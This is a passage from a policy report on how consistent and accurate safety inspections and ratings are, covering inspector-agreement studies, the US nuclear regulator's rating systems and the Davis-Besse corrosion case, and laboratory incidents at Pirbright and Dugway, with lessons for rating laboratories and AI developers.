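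A second difficulty is that the Australian standards were both few and broad, so the comparison can't show which of these mattered. Thirty-one precise rules might have done just as well. Wisconsin's 11 criteria and a British study of 48 care homes that the Braithwaites cite both suggest that much of the agreement between inspectors comes from keeping the list short. The British checklist had a reliability of 0.38, which rose to 0.67 when the researchers kept only the most consistent items.

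The countries also differed in ways that had little to do with the wording of their standards. In Australia, 93% of the homes' directors of nursing had taken a course on the standards, and homes rarely went to court over them. Braithwaite's theory of legal certainty depends on this shared understanding. The test in Australia compared only inspectors from the same state, and the Braithwaites suspected serious inconsistency between states.

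Nursing homes are also very different from pathogen laboratories, which have no residents to tell an inspector how well the containment is working. The paradox probably applies to research organisations when a checklist is too long for the time available. Stelling and colleagues applied 65 criteria to AI developers, which is much closer to 31 than to 1,000, so precision may not yet reduce agreement much there.

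### Changing the form, the training or the number of inspectors

The Dutch Health Care Inspectorate tried to make its inspectors more consistent. Its form for nursing homes had four ratings, from "no risk" to "very high risk", with a list of warning signs that inspectors could tick. Since any one of eight signs could justify a "slight risk" for pressure ulcers, that rating had at least eight possible meanings. Tuijn, van den Bergh and colleagues (2014), in *Experimental studies to improve the reliability and validity of regulatory judgments*, randomly assigned 25 inspectors to this form or a revised one, which had positive wording and made ticking the signs compulsory. The test used 16 written cases, half about pressure ulcers and half about the professionalism of staff. Fifteen inspectors completed it with the old form and nine with the new one.

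Four weeks later, 15 inspectors met. For each subject, they had half an hour to agree on how to rank four cases by risk. They then rated 16 new cases with the old form. In the table, agreement is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between cases. The match with experts is the correlation between the inspectors' scores and ratings that former inspectors had settled on beforehand.

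| Measure | Old form | New form | Old form after meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, professionalism | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Agreement, pressure ulcers | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Match with experts, professionalism | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Match with experts, pressure ulcers | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

Discussing cases improved agreement more than rewriting the form, which had little effect. The meeting also revealed reasons for disagreement that better wording would not have removed. Some inspectors never gave "no risk" on principle. Others avoided "very high risk" to keep a home's goodwill, and some judged the home on the day while others judged its progress over the years. The earlier *Evaluating instruments for regulation of health care in the Netherlands* (Tuijn, Robben and colleagues, 2011) found that ratings varied in meaning on both loosely and tightly structured forms.

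Adding inspectors helped as well. For N inspectors who each rate the same case separately, agreement is

ρ = V(cases) / [V(cases) + (V(inspectors) + V(error)) / N],

where V is the variation from each source. For professionalism with the old form, the three values are 0.41, 0.08 and 0.39. One inspector gives ρ = 0.47, while the average of three gives 0.72, which is better than the 0.59 for one inspector after the meeting. Three inspectors after the meeting would reach 0.81. Beyond three, each additional inspector adds little.

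The evidence for the meeting is weaker than the evidence on the form, since the researchers didn't choose at random who attended and the cases before and after were similar but not identical. *The reproducibility of psychiatric evaluations of work disability*, a study of Swiss psychiatrists who assess fitness for work, is also less encouraging about training. Intensive training may have brought the psychiatrists' scores closer together, but it did not improve reliability. This can happen if assessors all learn to give middling scores, because they then agree more without getting better at telling cases apart.

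English hospital inspectors agreed more about how serious a problem was than about what kind of problem it was. Boyd, Addicott and colleagues (2016), in *Are inspectors' assessments reliable?*, asked 286 of them to rate ten short extracts from inspection reports and assign each to one of five categories, such as safety or leadership. On a scale like kappa's, individual inspectors scored 0.79 for the ratings but only 0.34 for the categories. Simulated groups of five scored 0.85 and 0.55. Similarly, American inspectors could agree that something was wrong and still file it under different rules. A rater who publishes a separate grade for each category should therefore consider whether reviewers put the same evidence in the same category, as well as how harshly they judge it.

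### Food inspectors in Seattle

The Dutch and English inspectors rated written cases, which tests how they interpret evidence but not how they find it. *Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) reports an experiment on real inspections, run with the health department of King County, which includes Seattle. The researchers randomly assigned half of the county's food safety inspectors to peer review. For four months, these inspectors spent one day a week visiting restaurants and other food businesses in pairs, scoring each business separately and then discussing their differences.

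Ho and Elias (2019) report in *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* that the two inspectors cited major health code items differently in 60% of these visits. They had seen the same kitchen and agreed about the risks to food, so they mostly differed over what to write down. The department used the results to find the items that caused the most trouble, and wrote guidance and training on those items.

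Ho compared more than 28,000 inspections that members of the two groups carried out alone. Peer review raised the number of violations that inspectors detected and scored by 17% to 19%, and reduced differences between inspectors. Stanford Lawyer, the magazine of Ho's law school, says the increase came from inspectors who had been reluctant to cite violations. The county made peer review permanent, although substantial differences between inspectors remained.

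Of the three studies, this one gives the best evidence that a regulator can improve consistency in practice, because it combined random assignment with a large number of ordinary inspections. Nuclear inspectors may need something similar, since Ho cites a study of forty whose rates of detecting violations ranged from under 10% to over 60%. But King County has about 11,000 food businesses, so a reluctant inspector's low totals show up quickly. A regulator with nine laboratories would need years to learn whether an inspector was lenient or had visited the better ones.

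### Why agreement is not accuracy

Inspectors can agree with one another and all be wrong, just as a 12-inch ruler that is really 13 inches long gives everyone the same wrong answer, as Braithwaite and Braithwaite point out. In test theory, a score's correlation with the truth can't exceed the square root of its reliability. The Dutch meeting raised this maximum from 0.69 to 0.77 for professionalism scores, but their actual correlation with the truth could be much lower.

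The same Dutch results show that agreement can improve while average ratings become less accurate. After the meeting, inspectors agreed more with one another, and their ranking of the cases was closer to the experts'. But their average rating for professionalism moved from 0.26 points more lenient than the experts' to 0.85 points stricter. The meeting would therefore help a regulator that only needs to know which home to visit first, but it might lead a regulator that shuts every home above a certain score to shut too many.

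Inspectors can also agree because none of them checks thoroughly. Australian inspectors assessed whether residents controlled their own money by asking staff about the system, looking at some documents and talking to residents. Different inspectors reached the same rating this way, but a full audit might have uncovered fraud. American inspectors watched staff hand out medicines and often found errors in 10% or more of cases. The Australian visits consistently missed these errors. An inspector who checks more thoroughly than her colleagues therefore makes the system more accurate, even though she reduces agreement between inspectors.

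Some items are easy to agree on because they require so little. *Regulating Aged Care* (Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite, 2007) describes an American nursing home that regulators had ordered to write goals into its residents' care plans. One resident's goal was to keep food out of her purse on three days a week. Any two inspectors would agree that the plan contained a goal, but the home was so bad that the inspectors thought it should probably close. Dropping items that raters disagree on, as the British researchers did, could leave a checklist full of items like this one.

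Testing accuracy requires an outside measure of results. *Association between regulator inspection and ratings on primary care prescribing* compared the ratings of 6,771 English general practices with monthly data on their prescribing. Practices with better ratings had already been prescribing better before the inspections began, which is some evidence that the ratings reflected real differences between practices. Ho and Elias also looked for effects on health when King County began posting restaurant grades. After 18 months they had found no appreciable effect on food poisoning. Inspectors were citing fewer critical violations, apparently because the grades had made them more lenient, and a test of agreement won't detect a shift that all inspectors share.

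### What a rater of a few organisations would have to publish

A body that rates nine laboratories or AI developers would first have to publish the scores that each assessor gave alone, before any discussion, for every item and organisation. An average is not enough, because an A and an F can produce the same grade as two Cs. The AI Safety Index, for example, does not publish its reviewers' separate grades, so outsiders can't calculate how far the reviewers agree. Code names would protect the assessors' privacy and still show whether one of them is always harsh.

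Readers would also need to know what evidence each assessor saw and whether she collected it herself. If all of them read the same summary from the company, their agreement shows only that they interpret summaries alike. The scores after discussion should appear next to the original ones, with a reason for each change, because a confident assessor may have persuaded the others without being right. It would help to publish how often a final grade changes when one assessor's scores are left out. Boyd and colleagues warned that the method for combining the 40 ratings in a typical hospital inspection was arguably too sensitive to changes in a few of them.

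Even then, nine organisations are too few to measure agreement precisely. If two assessors give the same overall grade to seven of the nine, they agree 78% of the time, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 97%. Item scores provide more data, but each adds less information than an independent score would, because of the rater effect seen in ESG ratings.

Because there are only nine companies to score, the rater can also have its assessors score invented or anonymised cases, as the Dutch and English researchers did. Thirty cases would show much more about the assessors than nine companies can, and a famous name could not influence the scores. The cases can also test accuracy if experts settle the right answers beforehand. *Inter-rater reliability and validity of good pharmacy practices measures* describes a similar check during real visits in Uganda, where a senior inspector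 went with each pair of pharmacy inspectors and scored the same pharmacy independently. For dangerous research, some of the test cases should contain a fault that assessors can find only by connecting two items, such as fire doors that open while the exhaust fan is off. The rater could then publish how many of its assessors found it.

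## Two reactor rating systems compared

Until the late 1990s, boards of senior managers at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rated each nuclear power plant by judgment. In April 2000 the NRC introduced fixed criteria, with indicators, thresholds and set responses. The switch is the closest thing to a before-and-after test of the two methods in a dangerous industry, but it is a rough one. Every plant changed over together, so there was no comparison group. Inspection hours had also fallen by more than a third between 1995 and 2001, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

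### Grades from a board of managers

The older system, the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance (SALP), grew out of the Three Mile Island accident. Every 12 to 24 months, a board of NRC officials reviewed a plant's record and graded it in several broad areas. The NRC's *Implementing the Revised Systematic Assessment of Licencee Performance (SALP) Program* (1993), a letter to plant operators, cut these areas from seven to four: operations, maintenance, engineering and plant support. The board had four senior managers, typically three from the regional office and one from headquarters. They gave each area a category from 1 to 3, with most weight on the last six months, and wrote about two pages to explain it.

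Category 1 meant superior performance and category 3 meant acceptable performance, so even a plant rated 3 in every area was fit to run. Taylor, then the NRC's most senior staff official, gave the results for fiscal year 1995 in *Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance* (1996). In seven of the 44 reports, the site received a 1 in every area, and in six it received at least one 3. The other sites, about 31 of them, had some mixture of 1s and 2s, so the public could learn little from the ratings about how they differed. Sites with all 1s waited 24 months for their next review and had fewer inspections in the meantime.

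A second process dealt with the worst plants. From the late 1980s, senior NRC managers met to decide which plants to put on a watch list. According to the NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process Basis Document* (2022), listing usually led to a shutdown of one to two years, at a cost of perhaps $250 million to $500 million, and to trouble with investors. The head of an NRC region could veto the meeting's decision, and the results sometimes didn't fit the data on the plant.

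When the NRC asked for comments on SALP in 1995, 21 operators and their trade association replied, but no members of the public or campaign groups did. About two-thirds of respondents thought the 1993 changes had improved SALP, and one operator called the process fair and objective. But many wanted to abolish the numerical grades. They complained that the grades rested on opinion, that investors misread them, and that the reports were slow and mostly repeated what operators already knew. One group of managers said that an operator should be able to predict its own grade.

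These complaints came from companies with money at stake, but others shared some of them. *Preventing Problem Plants Requires More Effective NRC Action*, a 1997 GAO report, criticised the NRC for acting too late on plants whose safety was declining. By then Congress and the public were also complaining that NRC decisions were unpredictable and that regional offices treated similar problems differently.

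In 1998 the NRC's staff proposed to score every inspection finding by its importance to safety, add up the scores in each area and compare the totals with thresholds. The five commissioners who run the agency had doubts about the scoring. The industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, instead proposed a small set of objective indicators, each with its own thresholds, and the final design drew a good deal on that proposal. Capture theory gives some reason to be suspicious of the industry's influence, but the NRC developed the design in public workshops, and the panel that evaluated its six-month pilot included the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the agency.

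### From indicators to a fixed response

The Reactor Oversight Process divides safety into seven "cornerstones". Four concern the reactor: preventing events that start accidents, keeping emergency systems ready, maintaining the barriers around the fuel, and preparing for an emergency. Two cover radiation doses to the public and to workers, and the last covers security.

Two kinds of evidence feed into each cornerstone. Operators report performance indicators, such as the number of unplanned power changes or the amount of coolant leaking from the reactor. NRC inspectors check these figures and examine what the indicators don't cover. Every plant gets the same minimum programme of inspections, however good its record.

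Each indicator and each inspection finding then receives a colour. For most reactor faults, the colour depends on how much the fault raised the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core:

| Colour | Increase in the chance of core damage per year |
|---|---|
| Green | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 |

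NRC analysts determine a finding's colour using the "significance determination process", which relies on a mathematical model of the plant. Some findings, such as a badly run evacuation drill, have no clear effect on core damage, so the NRC sets the colour thresholds for them by how strong a response it thinks they need.

Finally, the action matrix turns the colours into a response. A cornerstone counts as degraded if it has one yellow input or three white ones. These were the columns in the edition in force from January 2023:

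| Column | What puts a plant there | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only green inputs | Minimum inspections |
| 2 | One or two white inputs in one broad area, such as reactor safety | Checks the operator's own analysis of the causes |
| 3 | One degraded cornerstone, or three white inputs in one area | Investigates for itself whether a weak safety culture contributed |
| 4 | Several or repeated degraded cornerstones, several yellow inputs, or one red | Also assesses the safety culture of the whole plant |
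| 5 | Unacceptable performance overall | Does not let the plant operate |

### One finding, step by step

Take an invented plant with two emergency diesel generators. During a test, one of them fails to start because a technician wired a relay wrongly 30 days earlier. The inspector first decides that the fault is more than minor and belongs to the cornerstone for emergency systems. An analyst then uses the plant model and finds that core damage is more likely by 6 in 100,000 per year while the generator is out of action. The fault lasted 30 days, so the increase is

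0.00006 × 30/365 = 0.0000049,

or about 1 in 200,000. The finding is white. The operator can contest this, but if the colour stands, the plant moves to column 2 and the NRC checks whether the operator has found out why the technician made the mistake.

Small changes in the facts would change the colour. If the test had taken place five days after the mistake, the increase would have been about 1 in 1.2 million, and the finding would have been green. If the same technician had worked on both generators, the analyst would have to allow for a common-cause failure. An adjustment that tripled the risk would make the finding yellow and put the plant in column 3. If nobody knew when the relay went wrong, the analyst would have to assume a date.

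The calculation is much better than arguing over whether maintenance deserves a 2 or a 3. The operator can check and dispute each number, and the calculation puts a wiring fault in Ohio and a stuck valve in Georgia on the same scale.

The matrix does not add up green findings. Ten separate faults that each raise the risk by 8 in 10 million add up to 8 in a million. A single finding of that size would be near the top of the white band, but a plant with the ten smaller ones stays in column 1. If the faults interact, the real increase could be far greater than their sum. The commissioners knew about this gap when, in June 1999, they told their staff to stop studying ways to analyse many small problems that could be significant in aggregate. One complaint about the old system had been that the NRC lumped minor violations together. The commissioners did ask for a process that could deal with the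 breakdown of a whole programme, such as a plant's programme for correcting its own faults.

### Where judgment remains

Inspectors still choose which equipment and records to look at and decide whether a fault is more than minor, and analysts still choose assumptions. The NRC can also depart from the action matrix, although the commissioners told staff in 2000 to do this rarely and to document and explain their reasons. Under the old system, regional heads did not have to explain their vetoes in this way. Column 5 has no numerical threshold, so the decision to close a plant still depends mostly on judgment.

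The designers left less room for judgment about management. They recognised three "cross-cutting" areas that affect every cornerstone: how well people do their work, whether staff feel free to raise concerns, and whether the plant finds and fixes its own problems. But they assumed weaknesses in these areas would eventually show up as coloured indicators or findings, so the NRC would not need to assess safety culture separately. In 1998 the commissioners had chosen to infer managers' competence from the plant's results over four other options, including assessing it directly.

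This assumption is reasonable for weaknesses that cause frequent small failures, but much riskier for a weakness whose first visible result could be an accident.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked tubes and eaten through six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining held back the high-pressure water, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If the lining had burst and the emergency systems had failed, the core would probably have melted. The workers found the hole by chance while repairing a tube, according to *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a summary of the NRC's inquiry.

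The acid had been corroding the reactor for at least four years. During that time, the NRC moved from its older methods to the new one, and it rated the operator, FirstEnergy, as a good performer under both. Davis-Besse received only green ratings from April 2000 until the discovery.

GAO found that the NRC's inspectors at the plant had seen most of the warning signs, but each had an explanation that seemed good enough at the time.

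| Sign | What people saw | Why they went no further |
|---|---|---|
| Coolant leakage | 0.15 to 0.25 gallons a minute after a repair in 1999, compared with about 0.06 before 1998 | The limit was 1 gallon a minute |
| Air coolers | Staff had to clean off boric acid 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001 | FirstEnergy made the cleaning a routine task |
| Radiation monitors | Boric acid clogged them hundreds of times, and the filters also collected rust | NRC reports treated this as a distraction for staff |
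| Vessel lid | Photographs from 2000 showed rust-coloured acid deposits | Inspectors assumed that FirstEnergy would clean the lid before restarting |
| Corrosion control | Acid had corroded bolts on a valve by 1999 | The NRC accepted the plan for improvement and never checked that FirstEnergy had finished it |

Someone who knew about corrosion and saw the whole table might have worked out that acid was dissolving steel somewhere inside the building, but nobody with that knowledge saw the table. The resident inspectors knew all the signs of leakage, but not what they meant. Some regional officials knew some of the signs, and the branch chief who supervised the inspection of the lid in 2000 said he knew nothing about the leaks. Specialists at headquarters understood boric acid, and the NRC had written to operators about it in 1988, after an industry study found that it could corrode up to four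 inches of steel a year. The regional inspector who oversaw the work in 2000 had never heard of these letters.

The two rating systems contributed in different ways to the failure to connect the warning signs. The older methods let inspectors write about anything, and reports from 1999 mention the leak, the acid and the rust. But the regional office's assessments of the plant between February 1997 and March 2000 mentioned leakage only once and never mentioned the acid or the rust. Officials were free to connect the signs but didn't, partly because they spent little time in their meetings on a plant with a good reputation.

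Under the new system, inspection reports could include only issues of more than minor significance, so the leak, which was under the limit, no longer appeared in them. The NRC also dropped its procedure for inspecting corrosion control, which inspectors had rarely found time to use. The new criteria removed the written record from which someone might still have connected the signs, though they did not cause the corrosion or the earlier failure to notice it.

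The leakage limit was itself a poor criterion. FirstEnergy later estimated that the cracked tube beside the hole had leaked about 0.025 gallons a minute, a fortieth of the limit. The NRC's stricter rule banned any leak from the reactor vessel, but nobody could apply it without knowing where the water was coming from. A criterion based on changes in leakage would have been more useful here, because leakage after the 1999 repair was still at least two and a half times its old level.

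The pattern looks clearer in hindsight than it did at the time. Operators write several hundred reports a month about problems at a plant, and most reveal nothing serious. A faulty valve did cause much of the leakage before 1999. NRC officials also told GAO that even if the specialists had heard about the signs, the agency would have acted only if it considered them significant. The NRC also depends on operators for accurate information. In 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution over false statements to the agency about the condition of the lid.

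### Seven more weeks

The NRC nearly closed Davis-Besse before anyone knew about the hole. In 2001, inspections at a plant in South Carolina found large cracks around the tubes in the vessel lid. The NRC asked operators of similar reactors to inspect their lids by the end of the year, which meant shutting down. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until Davis-Besse's refuelling at the end of March 2002. All six other reactors by the same manufacturer had cracked tubes and leaks, and the NRC's staff drafted an order to close Davis-Besse.

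The NRC had no guidance on when to order a shutdown, so its officials used its guidance on licence changes. This listed five principles, such as keeping adequate safety margins, but did not explain how to apply or weigh them. In September 2001 the staff concluded that Davis-Besse met only one of the five, and later that it probably didn't meet that one either. The NRC then accepted FirstEnergy's offer to run the reactor slightly cooler, assign an operator to start the emergency cooling, and shut down by 16 February. One official called the measures "window dressing", and the operator turned out to have other duties.

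The officials also had a number. They put the chance that a tube would break and cause a loss of coolant at 1 in 50 per year, and the chance that this would damage the core at about 1 in 370. Together these give

0.02 × 0.0027 = 0.000054,

or 1 in 18,500 per year. NRC guidance generally ruled out changes that added more than 1 in 100,000. For the extra seven weeks alone, the NRC calculated a risk of 1 in 200,000, although a proportionate share of the yearly figure is nearer 1 in 140,000. Even the lower figure was ten times the limit for temporary changes to a plant's technical rules. NRC officials replied that the situation was brief and that they had accepted higher risks elsewhere. They also disputed that this was the number they had used, but GAO found no record to support them.

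GAO's consultants thought the true risk was even higher, because the calculation left out corrosion, which was the actual danger. Even without corrosion, the estimate was high enough to have required a shutdown if it had been binding. But each official could decide how much weight to give it. Some relied on it to justify the delay, and one ignored it completely.

The NRC's inspector general concluded that the decision was driven largely by a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC denied this, but it had documented too little to settle the matter. NIRS, a group opposed to nuclear power, has published an analysis that accuses the agency of knowingly breaking its own safety policies. GAO was more cautious and said it couldn't judge whether the decision was reasonable. Either way, the episode is a good argument for fixed criteria for deciding when to act. A binding threshold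 would have closed the plant seven weeks earlier, and officials would have had to explain any exception in writing.

### What the NRC changed

After the discovery, the NRC suspended the Reactor Oversight Process at Davis-Besse and used it only as guidance for its inspectors. A special panel took over, using its own restart checklist. Safety culture, which the ratings had never measured directly, was one of the last items the panel resolved before the reactor restarted in March 2004.

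A task force looking for wider lessons blamed the plant for not giving safety problems enough attention. The NRC acknowledges that the task force also found that the plant, the industry and the agency had not adequately reviewed experience at other reactors. Senior managers accepted 49 of its 51 recommendations, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. Operators had to examine vessel lids more thoroughly, and inspectors received training on boric acid. Inspectors also had to review all of an operator's reports on plant conditions and look back over five years for recurring problems. This last change is the most relevant to interacting risks because it requires someone to read the minor items together.

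GAO recommended that the NRC go further by developing a method for spotting early signs of decline, including in safety culture, and specific guidance on shutdowns. The NRC rejected both, saying that its existing guidance on shutdowns was sufficient and that getting involved in how a company manages its staff would amount to running the plant. In a letter to GAO, the NRC (2004) also complained that the draft report lacked balance. GAO pointed out that several countries, including Canada, Finland and the United Kingdom, already assessed safety culture at their plants or reviewed the operators' own assessments.

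The commissioners moved partway towards GAO's position that August by telling staff to pay more attention to safety culture, and the new rules took effect in 2006. Inspectors label a finding with its underlying cause, such as poor decision-making. If the same label keeps recurring, the NRC can declare a cross-cutting issue and formally notify the operator. This process connects small findings that the action matrix treats separately, and it relies heavily on judgment.

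In 2014 the NRC's staff reviewed the data and concluded that these issues had not been a precursor to declining performance and did not justify the resources spent on them. The NRC tightened the criteria and removed the subjective questions. Some operators had also learned to dispute a label long after the inspection, when one more label would have created a pattern, so the NRC gave them 30 days to dispute one.

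The 2014 review is probably the best evidence on whether this kind of judgment adds anything to the colours, but it has two weaknesses. An operator that receives a formal warning may fix the problem, which would make a useful warning look like a false alarm. And if the NRC measured decline by later colours, the review could not show whether the labels reflected dangers that the colours do not show, such as the one at Davis-Besse.

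Some evidence suggests that the colours reflect real differences between plants. They broadly agree with the insurers' ratings, and Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) found in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance in U.S. nuclear power operations* that plants whose staff gave better answers about safety culture tended to do better on some of the NRC's measures at the time. No American power reactor has melted down since 1979, so nobody can say whether SALP or its successor is better at identifying the plant most likely to melt down. The newer system is preferable mainly because it is more predictable and easier to challenge.

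Since then the NRC has mostly tried to spend less effort on minor issues. From 2019, inspectors could drop a question of very low significance if it would take a lot of work to find out whether the plant's licence covered it. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise the Reactor Oversight Process to reduce unnecessary burdens, as part of an overhaul of its rules due by November 2026. These changes may save money without making reactors less safe, but minor issues were the only warning at Davis-Besse.

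### What carries over to research organisations

The NRC's colours depend on data and risk models that research organisations lack. In 2004 the United States had 104 licensed power reactors, many of them similar, with decades of operating records and a risk model for every plant. An analyst can therefore estimate how much a badly wired relay changes the chance of core damage. Nobody can yet make such an estimate for a torn glove in a pathogen laboratory or a missed evaluation at an AI developer, so a rater who gives those faults colours is still grading by judgment, as the SALP boards did.

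Even a good risk model can leave out the actual danger, as the NRC's calculation did at Davis-Besse. Risk models for research on new hazards will have more such omissions, so raters should rely less on calculated risks and keep more of the observations that don't fit the form.

The fixed response is easier to apply to research organisations because it doesn't need a risk model. A funder could decide in advance to suspend an experiment when two repairs to containment equipment are overdue, and to require anyone who wants an exception to publish the reasons. The threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, but officials would not have to invent a procedure while a company was pressing them for more time.

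Keeping minor observations is also easier in a small sector. Inspectors could record everything odd they notice, even if it doesn't affect the grade, and once a year a few specialists who haven't visited could read the whole list for each organisation. This might take a week for nine laboratories, but it would be a huge task for 104 reactors with several hundred reports a month from each. The specialists should read the lists of the best-rated laboratories just as carefully, since a good reputation was one reason officials asked so few questions at Davis-Besse.

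## What inquiries found about the inspections that came before

After workers found the hole at Davis-Besse, investigators could compare it with what inspectors had written about the plant. Inquiries into other failures allow the same comparison. A virus escaped from Pirbright in England, the US Army shipped live anthrax from Dugway in Utah for years, and a drum from Los Alamos National Laboratory burst in an underground store. Silicon Valley Bank is also a useful case, although it did no dangerous research, because its supervisors relied heavily on judgment and the Federal Reserve later published a detailed account of what they had seen.

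### How officials check American laboratories

The United States has no general law on laboratory biosafety with enforceable penalties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The Federal Select Agent Program is a partial exception. It covers anyone who holds a listed pathogen or toxin, including private companies, whose research otherwise mostly falls outside federal policy. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture's animal and plant health service (APHIS) jointly run it. It had 226 registered organisations at the end of 2023 and carried out 198 inspections that year.

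CDC uses a "complexity score" to decide how often to visit an organisation. The score depends on the organisation's size, the danger of its microbes, whether it uses animals, whether it inactivates pathogens, and its past compliance. An organisation that scores 100 or more can expect a visit about once a year. One that scores less will probably get a single visit between renewals of its registration, which happen at least every three years. Inspectors announce renewal visits and may contact the laboratory up to six months ahead, but they can make other visits with a day's notice or none. The program also encourages laboratories to rehearse for inspections with its checklists.

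After a visit, officials grade each breach as low, moderate or serious. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions*, in a version archived in 2020, lists a missed annual drill as low, a centrifuge without safety cups or sealed rotors as moderate, and failure to follow a validated method of inactivation as serious. A BSL-3 laboratory without inward airflow may have to stop work at once. Officials can also treat several breaches, or repeated ones, as a sign of systemic failure, whereas green findings don't count in the NRC's action matrix, however many there are. The program doesn't specify how many breaches it takes, so officials have to use their judgment.

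Regulators have recently changed the select agent list more than the inspections. In January 2025 they removed five agents, including three species of *Brucella*, and moved Nipah virus into Tier 1, the group with the strictest security, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *2025 SA Grams* (2025). In the program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List*, officials said they expected to write further rules on biosafety and security. CDC has also proposed a standard form for laboratories that discover select agents they had not registered, according to *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention proposes enhanced reporting* (2026).

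A larger change in July 2026 affected which research may go ahead. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes how the White House replaced oversight frameworks built around a short list of pathogens with an approach based on the possible consequences of the research. Lawyers would call this replacing a rule with a broad standard. The White House's *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026) gives agencies 180 days to write their own guidance, so researchers may not know until early 2027 how each agency will interpret it.

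The U.S. Department of Energy's report cards for national laboratories depend more on judgment. The department has used its current process for them since fiscal year 2006. Its *Brookhaven National Laboratory FY 2025 Report Card* gave the New York laboratory a B+ for environment, safety and health, the lowest passing grade.

The department does give bad grades. In 2024 it gave Fermilab's contractor poor marks for safety, leadership, business systems and maintenance, according to WTTW News' *Report Card Slams Budget Mismanagement, Safety Concerns at Fermilab* (2025). A new contractor took over in January 2025. WTTW News reported that the laboratory had no grade below B for 2025, and that its leadership grade had risen from C+ to B. Outsiders can't tell from the grades whether the laboratory improved quickly or officials were gentler with the new contractor.

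### Shared drains at Pirbright

Foot-and-mouth disease, a viral infection of cattle, sheep and pigs, did enormous damage to British farming in 2001. In August 2007 it reappeared on farms in Surrey near the Pirbright site, where three organisations worked with the same laboratory strain. *Foot & Mouth outbreak linked to process failings* (Raleigh, 2007) names them as the government-run Institute for Animal Health and two private companies, Merial and Stabilitech. The environment ministry, Defra, had licensed and inspected the work and allowed it to continue.

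Merial, a vaccine maker, treated its waste water, then sent it through underground drains to the institute for final treatment. The Health and Safety Executive's *Foot and Mouth outbreak in Surrey* (2007) reported that live virus could have entered these drains. Tree roots had pierced the pipes and some manhole covers did not seal properly, so virus could leak into the ground and reach the surface in heavy rain. Builders were digging nearby, and their lorries probably carried contaminated soil off the site and down a lane close to the first infected farm.

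Farmers Weekly's *Foot and mouth disease outbreak reports published* (2007) attributes the outbreak to a combination of broken pipes, heavy rain and missing biosecurity measures. The safety investigators thought the virus had probably entered the drains from Merial, but could not be certain which laboratory was responsible. They also found that Merial had met its duty to treat the waste before sending it on.

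Merial could meet that duty and still put live virus in the drains. In an invented example, a batch of waste contains 10 billion infectious particles, Merial's treatment destroys 99.9% of them, and the institute's treatment destroys the rest. Both treatments work as intended, so an inspector who scored them separately would give both full marks, but the pipe between them carries 10 million live particles. The pipe is therefore part of the containment and needs the same care as a laboratory wall.

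Nobody took that care, partly because the occupants disagreed about who should pay. WSWS (2007), a socialist news site, reported that Merial had written to Defra about the drains in July 2004, in a letter revealed by Channel 4 News. It also reported that the environment secretary had admitted a longstanding dispute between Merial and the institute over the cost of repairs. An assessor who asked who paid for each barrier would have found that the occupants had not agreed who should pay for the drains.

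Investigators also criticised each occupant separately. Personnel Today reported that Stabilitech lacked written procedures for some critical work, the institute's staff took weaker precautions when they cleared blocked drains, and Merial had no evidence of a permit system for digging around its discharge pipe. An inspector with a checklist would easily have noticed that Stabilitech's procedures were missing, but their absence was probably irrelevant to the escape. The digging mattered much more, but only because the pipe leaked and the soil left the site.

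Spratt chaired an independent review for the government (Spratt, 2007). The Independent's *Government lab blamed for foot-and-mouth* reported that he condemned "complacent" inspection and record-keeping at the site. Defra was both the regulator and a major customer of the institute, which probably made the problem worse. The government later moved such inspections to the Health and Safety Executive.

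The fault at Pirbright therefore lay partly in the criteria, which let Merial discharge waste that could still contain live virus, and partly in officials' judgment about a known problem. But the biggest weakness was the division of responsibility. None of the occupants would pay to repair the faulty pipe, and more detailed criteria for each of them would not have changed that.

### Live anthrax from Dugway

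Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, irradiated anthrax spores to kill them and sent them to laboratories that developed and tested equipment for detecting anthrax. In May 2015 the Defense Department discovered that some were still alive. By then Dugway had been shipping them to nearly 200 laboratories over about a decade. Food Safety News' *GAO says USDA needs to tighten up policies at certain labs* (2017) describes a similar case, in which a private laboratory repeatedly sent a toxic form of ricin to a federal training centre from 2011 onwards.

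The Select Agent Program had inspected Dugway and left its registration in place. The program's regulations did not cover dead spores, so once Dugway declared a batch inactivated, the program no longer controlled its shipment. Recipients also trusted the declaration and took fewer precautions than they would have with live spores. Their safety therefore depended entirely on Dugway's radiation treatment and the test that followed it.

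That test looked for growth in a small sample from each batch. Suppose ten spores survive the radiation and the laboratory tests 5% of the batch. The chance that the sample contains none of the ten is

0.95¹⁰ = 0.60,

so a batch with live spores passes 60% of the time. To reduce this to 1%, the laboratory would have to test 37% of the batch and would have much less left to ship. If it treats 30 batches in the same way, about 18 will pass with live spores in them. An inspector who checks only whether staff carried out the test will find nothing wrong.

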